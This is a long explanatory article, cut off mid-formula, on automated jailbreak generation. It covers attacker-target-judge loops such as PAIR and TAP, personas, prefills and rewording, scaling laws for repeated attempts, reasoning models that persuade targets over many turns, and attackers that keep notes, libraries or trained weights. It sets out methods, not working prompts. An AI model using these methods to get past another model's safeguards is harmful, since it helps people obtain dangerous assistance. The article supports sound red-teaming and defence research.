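# Automated jailbreak generation: how one language model searches for ways past another's safeguards, and how soon after release bypasses appear

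## What is a jailbreak, and why would one model look for jailbreaks in another?

Automated jailbreak generation means using one language model to find inputs that get past another's safeguards. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions but refuse some requests, such as those for help with a nerve agent or with breaking into a hospital's network. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Users began sharing handwritten jailbreaks as soon as ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and within a year researchers were using language models to write them.

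The target model is the model under attack, together with any filters around it. The attacker model writes and revises the inputs. The judge decides whether an attempt worked, and may be another model, a simpler program or a person.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Most of what a model can do comes from pre-training, in which the developer trains it to predict text from a large, varied collection. It learns to refuse later, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and the developer adjusts it to produce more of what they rated highly, including refusals of dangerous requests. Because the model learns from examples rather than written rules, whether it refuses a request unlike any of those examples depends on how well it generalizes. Developers also train on known jailbreaks, a practice called adversarial training, but as Bengio, Clare and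 colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they need an example of a specific failure before they can train against it.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the explanation for jailbreaks that later papers keep returning to. The first cause it gives is competing objectives. A model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these goals conflict. Refusing would then mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless, or breaking off a text in a way that almost never happens in pre-training data. The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more ground than safety training, so a model can read and answer requests in forms that don't appear in any of its refusal examples.

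Wei and colleagues tested the idea by building attacks from it and trying them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were among the strongest models of early 2023. Thirty-two of the requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own testing, so safety training had already addressed them. The researchers did not look at another 317 until they had collected their data. The attacks got answers to more than 96% of the requests, and to all 32 from the developers. An on-topic answer counted as a success whether or not it was accurate, so these figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how much their answers would help a criminal. The control runs are probably better evidence for the mechanism, because when the researchers reversed the instructions designed to create the conflict, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answer to any request in the set.

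These two failure modes may not fully explain why jailbreaks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the causes are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation on a newer model by combining techniques that the model resists individually, on the theory that safety training did not cover the combination.

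Wei and colleagues also argued that scale alone would not solve the problem, since a bigger model has the same conflict built into its training and more abilities for safety training to miss. That has held up fairly well. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), Davies reported that the more capable models in an attack competition resisted only somewhat better. He said the large gains came from companies that put effort into safeguards.

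### The layers around the model

Much of that effort goes into safeguards outside the model. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. A classifier is a smaller system that checks the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Offline monitoring looks at patterns of use afterwards, so that a provider can close an account or study an attack that got through. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

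Security engineers call such layering defence in depth, because if one measure fails, others remain. Every layer makes mistakes, but the developer can choose which kind. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block on purpose, so that an attack that barely gets past them reaches nothing dangerous. This means that legitimate users have some requests refused. Filters have not always added much protection. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested three on hand-written jailbreaks, and they lowered the attack success rate (the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds) by at most 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1.

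When a model has several layers of safeguards, the word "jailbreak" covers findings of very different scope. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe, because a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model and the jailbreak gets accurate help through all of them, rather than just provoking one toxic reply. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group FAR.AI, counts a method as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of test requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. That threshold is a convention, and a method that worked on 70% would still be a concern. Developers and hackers also disagree about whether a given result is a jailbreak at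 all, as they did over Fable 5 shortly after its launch (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though the literature often conflates them. It makes a model obey instructions from someone not entitled to give them, for example through text hidden in a web page that the model reads on a user's behalf. The user is usually the victim, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists prompt injection among jailbreaking strategies, and the techniques do overlap. But we can infer little about the success rate of one from that of the other. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but the chart supporting this statement shows prompt injections.

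### Personas, prefills and phrasings

A persona is a role that a prompt asks the model to adopt. Playing a role is itself an instruction, so the objectives can compete here too, and the habit of refusing seems to belong partly to the default character, the helpful assistant that users normally meet. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined this in Qwen 3 32B, a model whose weights anyone can download. It measured how far the model's internal activity was from the assistant character, and found that it was far away after the opening message cast the model as a participant in a financial crime. When the activity was capped to keep it in the normal range, the model still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or offered ethical alternatives. Without the cap, a series of ordinary how-to questions also moved the model back towards the assistant. This was a single conversation, so it illustrates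 the mechanism but doesn't show how often personas work.

A prefill is text placed at the start of the target's reply, which the target then continues. Developers have offered prefilling as a feature because it gives customers more control over the answer, but it can also bypass refusal training. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), that training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which a prefill supplies. The model learns to open with a refusal, but learns much less about how to continue a reply that opens another way. The same paper found that training that reached further into the reply made models harder to attack this way. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense.

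Phrasing matters because the refusal examples came in particular wordings, languages and formats, and a request can keep its meaning without resembling any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages with little training data, and notes that users sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Filters have the same weakness. If a classifier is less capable than the model it protects, an oddly phrased request may be intelligible to the model but not to the classifier, which is why Wei and colleagues wanted safeguards to be as sophisticated as the models themselves.

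### From hand-written prompts to attacker loops

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's agreement, to find its weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to simulations that the US military ran in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. People at first red-teamed language models by hand, and Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with a public collection of 38,961 such attacks.

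Earlier the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had used one language model to write questions, a large chatbot to answer them, and a classifier to pick out the offensive answers. Half a million questions, generated without any examples to copy, drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. Reinforcement learning on the question-writer pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word because training had converged on a single approach. Paid human testers wrote different kinds of questions, 36% of which were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the model's. Perez and colleagues recommended the method as a complement to manual testing. The chatbot was a pre-trained model steered by a written prompt, so there was little refusal training to defeat. Later work kept the division of labour between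 writer, target and judge.

After ChatGPT was released, members of the public began writing jailbreaks by hand. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. They came from 803 accounts, most of which posted only one, while 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The five most effective reached success rates of 0.95 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks had success rates below 0.1. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective ones, their success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.857. The update seems to have blocked particular wordings more than the methods behind them, and a language model can easily reword a text.

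*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, October 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the first attack to run as a feedback loop between models. An attacker model writes an input, the target replies and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the input, reply and score go back to the attacker, which tries again. PAIR needs no access to the target's inner workings and often succeeded within twenty queries. GCG, a leading automated attack at the time, needed the target's weights and about 256,000 queries, and it produced strings that mean nothing to a human reader. PAIR's success rate varied sharply between targets. On a standard set of 100 forbidden behaviours, it was 88% with the open model Vicuna, 73% with Gemini Pro, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama-2, and 3% and zero with two versions of Claude.

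Two months later, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR with branching and pruning. In the resulting method, TAP, the attacker model writes several variations at each step, an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and the best of the rest become the starting points for the next step. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded for 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. Removing branching reduced success against GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Removing pruning reduced it much less but nearly doubled the number of queries. The percentages in the TAP and PAIR papers are not comparable because the two teams used different requests and different judges.

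### Who wants the search automated

Automated search appeals to developers because refusal training needs examples of each weakness before it can fix it, and finding those examples by hand is slow and expensive. Chao and colleagues add that the work exposes people to large amounts of toxic text. People also cannot try every possible attack. Timm and colleagues catalogued 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public jailbreaks, and counted more than 100 million ways to combine them. That count does not include changes an attacker model could make in response to a target's replies. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, so it aims to work with its partners to find the major jailbreaks before malicious actors do.

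Public institutes do similar work from outside the companies. Davies says his team routinely finds attacks, reports them and helps to fix them, for example with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and with Anthropic on its classifiers. Outside testers also have to compare companies' models because, as Timm and colleagues warn, a terrorist whom one model refuses can look for one that will help. Automation lets a small team run the same attacks on every new model, which is hard to do by hand.

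The argument that criminals would use one model to jailbreak another rests more on incentive than on documented practice. Mehrotra and colleagues observe that anyone can use an automated attack without understanding language models, because the expertise is built into the tool. There is also a market for jailbreaks, which Shen and colleagues noted in 2023 were appearing more and more in underground services that exploit public models. Such a service has to replace its jailbreaks whenever a developer blocks them, and an attacker loop could rewrite them.

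## How does an attacker model search for a jailbreak?

An automated jailbreak search runs in a loop like PAIR's, in which the attacker proposes an input, tries it on the target, and revises it after a judge scores the reply. The search stops when the judge scores a reply as a success or the attacker reaches its query budget, the number of times it may query the target.

The attacker starts with a forbidden request that it tries to get the target to answer. It seldom sends the request unchanged, because refusal training covers direct requests best. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat each model's output as random. The attacker could write many different inputs for the same goal, some likelier than others, and the target could write many different replies to the same input. The same input can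 therefore be refused on one try and answered on the next, so a single failure is weak evidence that an input won't work.

Some judges return only yes or no, while others give a grade, which helps the search more. Suppose one input gets a refusal and another gets a vague answer that stays on the topic. A yes-or-no judge marks both as failures, but a judge that gives grades ranks the second higher, so the attacker can refine that input. The judge's errors also skew the search. If empty answers that sound harmful get high scores, the attacker will drift towards inputs that produce them.

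Methods differ most in what the attacker does after a failed attempt. In independent sampling, it ignores the failure and draws another input. In step-by-step refinement, as in PAIR, it uses the failure to write the next input. Branching with pruning, as in TAP, applies the same refinement to several lines of attempts in parallel.

### How the possibilities multiply

The attacker mostly recombines ingredients such as personas, prefills and phrasings, though it could in principle send any text. Choosing one ingredient doesn't rule out another, so the possibilities multiply. An attacker with 20 personas, 20 prefills and 20 phrasings has 60 ingredients but 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, or 160,000 if it can also write in any of 20 languages. The 67 building blocks that FAR.AI's researchers catalogued would give 2,211 pairs and 47,905 triples if they could all be combined with one another.

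This is a problem for the developer, who can train a model to resist each of the 60 ingredients and still leave most of the 8,000 combinations untested. The attacker needs only one that works, but can't try everything either. At one query per second, trying the 100 million combinations that FAR.AI counted would take more than three years for a single forbidden request. So the attacker has to guess which combinations to try, and a language model helps because it can read a refusal and infer what triggered it.

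### Prefills depend on the interface

An attacker puts personas and phrasings in the user's message, which every chatbot has to accept. A prefill goes in the target's own reply, so an attacker can supply one only if the interface lets users write there. A company that hosts its model can block prefills by rejecting any request that contains one.

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to recommend prefilling to customers who wanted answers in a fixed format, or who wanted the model to stay in character during role-play. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a prefilled request to either model returns an error, as it did on version 5.1. The guide tells customers to put their instructions in the system prompt, which the customer writes before the conversation starts. Whatever the reason for the change, attackers who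 reach these models through Anthropic's interface can no longer use prefills.

Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, lists OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock service and Anthropic (starting with Claude 4.6) among those that block prefills. But he found that both open and closed models were vulnerable when he reached them through providers that still accept prefills. How easy a model is to attack can therefore depend on who serves it.

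Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls the program that assembles its input, so no host can stop them from writing the start of the model's reply. The model then continues from that text. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* tested more than 20 prefill strategies and found them consistently effective against all the major open-weight models of the time. Some large reasoning models resisted generic prefills, but not ones tailored to them. A developer can train its next model to resist these attacks, but it can't recall copies people already have. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, notes that once someone shares a bypass for such a copy, it keeps working indefinitely.

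Published success rates for attacks that use prefills on open-weight models are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed on hosted models that reject prefills.

### What repetition alone achieves

Independent sampling is the simplest search to analyse. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds. One try then fails with probability 1 − p, and n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that the tries are independent and p stays the same. The chance of at least one success is therefore

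1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.01, this comes to 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. A safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 is therefore weak against an attacker who can automate them. For any small p, about 1/p tries give a 63% chance and about 3/p tries give 95%.

The chance p that an attempt succeeds depends on both the attacker and the target, because a better attacker makes more of its attempts where they are more likely to work. The attempts may also not be independent. If a provider notices them and closes the account after 40, the attacker never gets to 300.

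More importantly, p differs between requests. Suppose half the requests in a test have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0.0001. The average is still about 0.01, but after 300 tries per request the attacker has succeeded on 99.8% of the easy half and only 3% of the hard half. That is about 51% overall, compared with 95% if every request had p = 0.01.

| Tries per request | Broken, if every request has p = 0.01 | Broken, if half have p = 0.02 and half have p = 0.0001 |
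|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 300 | 95% | 51% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 98% |

These two cases look almost the same in a test with ten tries per request. By 300 tries they differ vastly, because the attacker has already succeeded on the easy requests and is directing nearly all its effort at the hard ones. This is why real curves flatten, and why the average success rate on one try poorly predicts what a persistent attacker will achieve.

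### Predicting the curve

Feng and colleagues replace the two groups in this example with a continuous spread of chances, described by a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They prove that the share of requests still unbroken after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α. The more requests there are with a chance of success close to zero, the smaller α is and the slower the decline. If α is 0.4, making ten times as many tries leaves 40% of the previously unbroken requests still unbroken. If every request instead had p = 0.01, going from 100 tries to 1,000 would cut the unbroken share from 37% to 0.004%.

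Feng and colleagues measured how the attack success rate rose over up to 1,000 tries per request, using 159 requests from the standard HarmBench benchmark. They tested three attackers against two targets (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and scored the results with two judges. In all twelve combinations, the attacker got the target to comply with between 72% and 100% of the requests within 1,000 tries. One attacker only made small random changes to the text, and against GPT-4.1-mini it succeeded on 93% of requests according to one judge and 89% according to the other.

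The ranking of attackers changed with the number of tries. On a single try, a model trained to write adversarial endings for requests did better against GPT-4.1-mini than the random changes did. By 15 tries the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the model. So a table that ranks attacks by their success on one try may put them in the wrong order for an attacker who can make more tries, and presumably the same is true of tables that rank targets.

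Since 1,000 tries per request are expensive, a tester may want to predict the result from only 100. The obvious method puts each request's observed success rate into the formula above. Its predictions missed the measured result by an average of 12 percentage points, and they underestimated the risk. A request with p = 0.0001 will almost certainly show no success in 100 tries, so this method predicts that it will never break. Fitting the whole distribution avoids this error because it allows for requests that are hard but breakable. It reduced the average error to 1.7 points.

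The curve does not always have this shape. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026), a Harvard study, finds two regimes and explains them using the probability of a safe reply. For each request, let P be the probability that one reply is safe. The probability that k replies are all safe is P^k, so the share of requests still unbroken after k samples is the average of P^k over all requests. As k grows, requests with a low P contribute almost nothing to this average, so the curve's shape at large budgets depends on the requests most likely to get a safe reply.

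If some requests have a chance of an unsafe reply arbitrarily close to zero, the share of requests still unbroken after k tries falls polynomially, in proportion to k^−ν, where ν is larger when such requests are rarer. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of an unsafe reply, the share falls in proportion to k^−ν × e^−μk. The exponential factor eventually dominates, and the share then falls much faster. Both earlier examples are of this second kind. When every request has p = 0.01, μ is about 0.01 and the exponential fall is visible within a few hundred tries. In the mixed case, the safest requests have p = 0.0001, so μ is about 0.0001 and the exponential fall takes thousands of tries to show.

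Halder and colleagues drew repeated samples from Llama and OLMo models, with and without an adversarial string in the prompt. (They call these strings prompt injections, but the attacker is the user, so they are jailbreaks.) Without the string, the success rate grew polynomially with the number of samples. With it, growth could become exponential, as it did for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. For a stronger GPT model, growth stayed close to polynomial even under attack. They interpret these results as depending on how strong the attack is relative to the safety training. With a strong model, there are still some requests for which the attack almost always fails, but a strong attack on a weak model leaves no such requests.

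They also give a toy model borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. The possible replies fall into clusters, a few of which are unsafe, and the adversarial string shifts probability towards the unsafe ones. A small shift produces the polynomial curve, and a large shift produces the exponential one. The toy model shows that a single mechanism could account for both regimes, though its replies are strings of binary digits and it is very different from an actual language model.

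Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both of these claims. He ran up to 10,000 variants of each of 400 requests on two small Qwen models. Under a power law the exponent would stay constant, but it rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 within the first thousand, with no sign of levelling off. His own formula assumes that the barrier an attacker has to clear varies in height between requests, roughly following a bell curve. He fitted it to the first 100 variants and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after more variants to within a factor of about 1.2. The formula of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2 on the two models.

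Biroli also thinks that the switch to exponential growth may be an effect of small test sets. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once all the others have broken, the curve is that request's curve, which falls exponentially, as (1 − p)^n does. When he cut his 400 requests into smaller random subsets, the switch came earlier, as it should if the size of the list were responsible. This is consistent with the Harvard theory, which predicts an exponential fall whenever the safest request has a minimum chance of breaking, as it always does in a finite list. But the result makes it risky to treat the switch as a property of the model, at least on a benchmark of a few hundred requests.

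Biroli's evidence is limited. All his targets were open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, most of his variants came from adding noise to the model's internal representation of the request instead of rewriting it, and his main judge flagged many harmless answers. But one of his conclusions would be useful to developers if it holds more widely. For a given average barrier height, a model whose barriers vary more between requests does worse against an attacker with few tries and better against one with many. The table above shows a version of this, since the mixed case resists attack far longer at large budgets. Whether this helps depends on which requests have the high barriers, which a success rate that counts every request equally can't show.

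### Learning from failed tries

None of these formulas covers an attacker that learns from each failure before trying again, and Biroli explicitly excludes methods such as PAIR from his. For such an attacker, p can change from one try to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point per try. The chance of success within 20 tries is then about 90%, compared with 18% if p had stayed at 1%. The attacker can also misread the refusals, keep refining a bad idea and do worse than if it had started afresh.

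In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested which of these is more typical. The paper is mainly about an attacker that OpenAI trained for the purpose, but this experiment used an internal OpenAI model that was not trained for this and lacked the usual refusals. Its weights were frozen. In one condition it made N independent tries on a model from the GPT-5 series. In the other it made N tries in sequence and saw the result of each before writing the next. Success rose with N in both conditions, but the sequential attacker did better for the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number increased.

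The lead plausibly grows because feedback helps where independent sampling is weakest. Once the easy requests have been jailbroken, an attacker that samples independently keeps drawing on the same ideas that have already failed on the rest, while one that sees the refusals can try different ideas.

In this test, the attacker had to make the target break an instruction from its developer or its system prompt, which is closer to prompt injection than to extracting dangerous knowledge. The direction of the effect probably carries over to jailbreaks, but its size may not. Wallace and colleagues also describe a testing tool that can return more than an outsider would normally see, including the probabilities the target assigned to its tokens and comments from judge models. Refinement should help less when the attacker sees only the text of a refusal.

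Independent tries still have one practical advantage in that they can all run at the same time. Each sequential try has to wait for the one before it, and the record the attacker must reread gets longer with each step.

A single chain of refinements can also get stuck because an early idea shapes everything after it. TAP protects against this by branching, but the number of branches grows exponentially. If every attempt led to three revisions, the tenth round would contain 3^10 = 59,049 attempts. Pruning keeps the number manageable, but the evaluator model may discard an odd-looking revision that would have worked.

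In TAP, a fixed program decides when to branch and what to prune. OpenAI's setup leaves this to the attacker model, which can save drafts as files, edit them, write code that generates variants and choose which to test. Whether the attacker refines one draft or branches into several can therefore vary from run to run.

Few studies so far have compared whole families of methods. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* measured success against computing effort for optimisation-based attacks, self-refinement, sampling and genetic algorithms (which breed new inputs from the best old ones). Methods that write prompts used computing power more efficiently than optimisation did. Success followed a saturating exponential curve, rising steeply at first and then levelling off, so extra computing power eventually helps the attacker very little.

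### Reasoning models as persuaders

PAIR sends each revised input to the target as a new conversation. An attacker can also stay in one conversation and use the target's earlier answers to lead it toward later ones. The attacker then revises its input between turns, and the target's context includes the whole history.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used four reasoning models as attackers. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, and the targets were nine widely used models of 2025. In each conversation, the attacker got written instructions and one of 70 harmful requests as its goal, then talked to the target for ten turns with no further human involvement. The target could not see the attacker's reasoning. Running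 every combination of attacker, target and request once produced 25,200 replies. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests received the top score at least once, anywhere in the experiment. It is not the share of conversations that succeeded, or the share of requests that any one attacker broke on any one target. Each request had 36 pairings of attacker and target, with ten replies in each, so it had 360 chances to reach the top score. If those chances were independent, which they were not, a 1% success rate per reply would have been enough to produce a figure of 97%. Even for cybercrime, where the attackers did best, only 7.9% of replies got the top score.

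Success rates varied widely between target models. Counting a request as broken if any of the four attackers got a top score for it, the rate was 90% for DeepSeek-V3, 71% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, 61% for GPT-4o, 34% for o4-mini, 33% for Llama 3.1 70B and 2.9% (two requests out of 70) for Claude 4 Sonnet. These models came out within about a year of one another, so the differences probably depend more on how much their developers invested in safeguards than on the state of the art at the time.

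The attackers differed almost as widely. Across all nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often disclosed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused the roles and began steering the conversation towards safety. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini usually stopped after one success. DeepSeek-R1 did so partly because its own refusal training took effect once it recognised what it had obtained. Grok 3 Mini carried on and asked for more detail. An attacker's safety training can therefore limit an attack too, though it evidently had little effect in three of these four models.

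Two control experiments support the claim that the conversations caused the targets to comply. When the researchers put the 70 requests to the targets directly, the average score was below 0.5, and even the most compliant target gave top-scoring answers to only about 4% of them. They also replaced the attacker with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, and gave it the same instructions. Only four of its 900 exchanges reached the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack, but one non-reasoning model is limited evidence for that, and Qwen3's failure shows that reasoning was not sufficient.

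The word "autonomous" in the title also needs some care, because the models carried out the attack by themselves but people supplied much of the strategy. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not work. The attackers succeeded with detailed instructions that the researchers had refined through extensive testing, and they mostly used the methods of persuasion those instructions suggested. The researchers checked the accuracy of only some answers, so the scores measure how usable the guidance looked. They also ran each combination only once, so we can't tell from the study how much repeated attempts would have added.

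A simple countermeasure did well in a small test. Every message the target received included a fixed reminder to refuse if the conversation had been escalating towards harm. When DeepSeek-R1 attacked using ten of the requests, five of the 900 replies reached the top score. The researchers did not measure how often the reminder would make a model refuse legitimate users. The attacker also did not adapt to the reminder, whereas a person who knew about it could.

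Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models gets better at breaking the safeguards of earlier ones. Their four attackers all come from the same period, so they can't establish a trend. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 500 pairings of attacker and target across a wide range of abilities, and it found that more capable models made better attackers. It also found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An attacker that can jailbreak today's models should therefore become less effective against their successors unless someone upgrades it too.

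## What do memory and training add to the attacker?

An attacker model can store lessons in the current conversation, in notes or a library that it carries between tasks, or in its own weights. PAIR and TAP use only the conversation, so the attacker loses those lessons when it moves to the next forbidden request and may have to rediscover the same idea many times.

Notes and libraries remain available after the task ends. They are ordinary text or code, so a person can read them, correct them and give them to a different attacker model. But they only help if the attacker finds the right entry and can apply it. Training makes the attacker more likely to write the kind of input that worked before, without having to look anything up. However, it requires changing the attacker's weights, which most outsiders can only do with an open-weight model, and nobody can easily read what the attacker has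 learned.

### Notes and libraries

In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks. In each cycle, the agent reads the latest results, guesses what caused them and edits the program to test that guess. The new version runs for five minutes against one or more targets, and three judge models vote on each reply. The success rate makes up 60% of the program's score, and variety and coverage make up the rest. The agent keeps the edit if the score rises and otherwise undoes it. Either way, it records the guess and the outcome in a file of notes that it consults before later edits, so it can still learn from edits it has undone.

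The researchers ran this twice, for 36 cycles against four moderately resistant models and for 150 cycles against two more resistant ones. They compiled a list of 200 jailbreaks from each run and tested both lists on 11 models, alongside eight existing test sets. On the five models that neither run had attacked, the list from the easier run succeeded 40% of the time, 17 percentage points more than the strongest existing set. Results varied widely by model. On GPT-4.1-mini the new list succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 37% for the strongest existing set, but on Kimi-K2.5 it did slightly worse than that set, and on GPT-5.2 it succeeded only 3% of the time. The list from the harder run had a lower average success rate, 35.7%, but its results were more even, at 40% to 45% on four of the five models and 8.5% on GPT-5.2. Gautam and colleagues think that tougher targets forced the agent to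 look for weaknesses that many models share.

The two runs cost $116 in total and took about 15 hours altogether. More than half of the money was spent on judging. The easier run found 579 jailbreaks at about 7 cents each. The harder run found 258 at about 29 cents each, after a long stretch in which little worked.

It is unclear how much the notes contributed, because the researchers did not run the agent without them. They tested three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1, all with notes. In the last 13 of 30 cycles, success averaged 46% for an agent that could only adjust numbers in the program, 64% for one that could also add new written techniques, and 79% for one that could rewrite anything, so the freedom to rewrite the program helped. The two main runs shared no notes, so the study covers memory only within one project.

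*JailbreakSkill* offers a more direct test of memory. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, built a library of 16 attack methods from published work. Each entry explains when to use the method and how to apply it, and some include code. For each forbidden request, a planner picks a method, another model uses it to write the input, and the judge's score goes into a record that covers all earlier requests. The planner ranks the methods by

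average score + β × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the method on this type of request, N is the number of tries of all methods on this type, and β sets how much it explores. The average favours methods with a good record, while the square root favours methods with few tries. A method that failed on its only try will therefore get another chance sooner than one that failed fifty times.

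To measure how much the record of successful methods helped, Wen and colleagues compared this ranking with choosing from the same library in random order, allowing up to ten tries per request against eight target models. The ranking raised the success rate from 63.9% to 72.0% on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, and from 60.7% to 68.1% on HarmBench. It also reduced the average number of tries from about 6.0 to 4.1 on AdvBench and from about 6.2 to 4.6 on HarmBench. The advantage in success rate would disappear at 16 tries, because both versions would have used every method in the library.

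The system can also add to its library. It groups the requests it failed to break, looks for common reasons for the failures, and writes new methods by revising or combining old ones or by starting from scratch. It keeps a new method if it breaks at least one previously unbroken request. Across five target models, the success rate on AdvBench was 56.7% before this step and 74.2% after it. On HarmBench, it was 54.5% before and 67.9% after.

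These gains overstate the value of the new methods, because the lower figures allow up to 10 tries per request and the higher ones up to 30. Attackers that carry nothing between requests also improve with 30 tries. The results that Wen and colleagues give for the same five targets imply that TAP gained 12.3 points on AdvBench and 11.3 on HarmBench from the extra tries. ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests by a fixed procedure, gained 16.4 and 17.8. When every system gets 30 tries, which is a fairer comparison, JailbreakSkill averages 71.1% over the two benchmarks and TAP, its best rival, averages 63.1%, although TAP is slightly ahead on AdvBench.

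The new methods seem to have helped a great deal against one target, GPT-5.4. With more tries, the success rate against it on AdvBench rose from 13.9% to 62.5%, while none of the four rival systems gained more than 17 points from the same increase.

A library is most useful if its entries work on targets other than the ones they were developed against. Wen and colleagues took seven of the most productive new methods and gave each a single try on requests not used to develop it. The average success rate was 36.2% on the models the methods were developed against. On two models the system had not used to develop methods, it was 40.6% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 25.6% (GLM 5.2). Individual results ranged from zero to 77%. An attacker that inherits someone else's library would start with an advantage, but would still need to find out which entries work on its own target.

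### Changing the weights during an attack

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker during the attack in *RED-TTT*. For each forbidden request, the attacker writes a batch of inputs, and the target's replies are scored. The system then adjusts a small set of extra weights attached to the attacker, which writes the next batch. The system discards these adjustments when the attack on that request ends, so nothing learned from one request carries over to the next.

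When an attacker trains on a single hard request, every early attempt may fail, and a yes-or-no judge would then give it nothing to learn from. Hu and colleagues therefore use a graded score that gives some credit to replies that partly comply and less to inputs that have drifted from the original request.

They also had to change what the training rewards. Reinforcement learning usually tries to raise the average score, but an attack needs only one success. For a batch of n attempts with scores r₁ to rₙ, the method gives attempt i the weight

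Aᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ) − 1/n.

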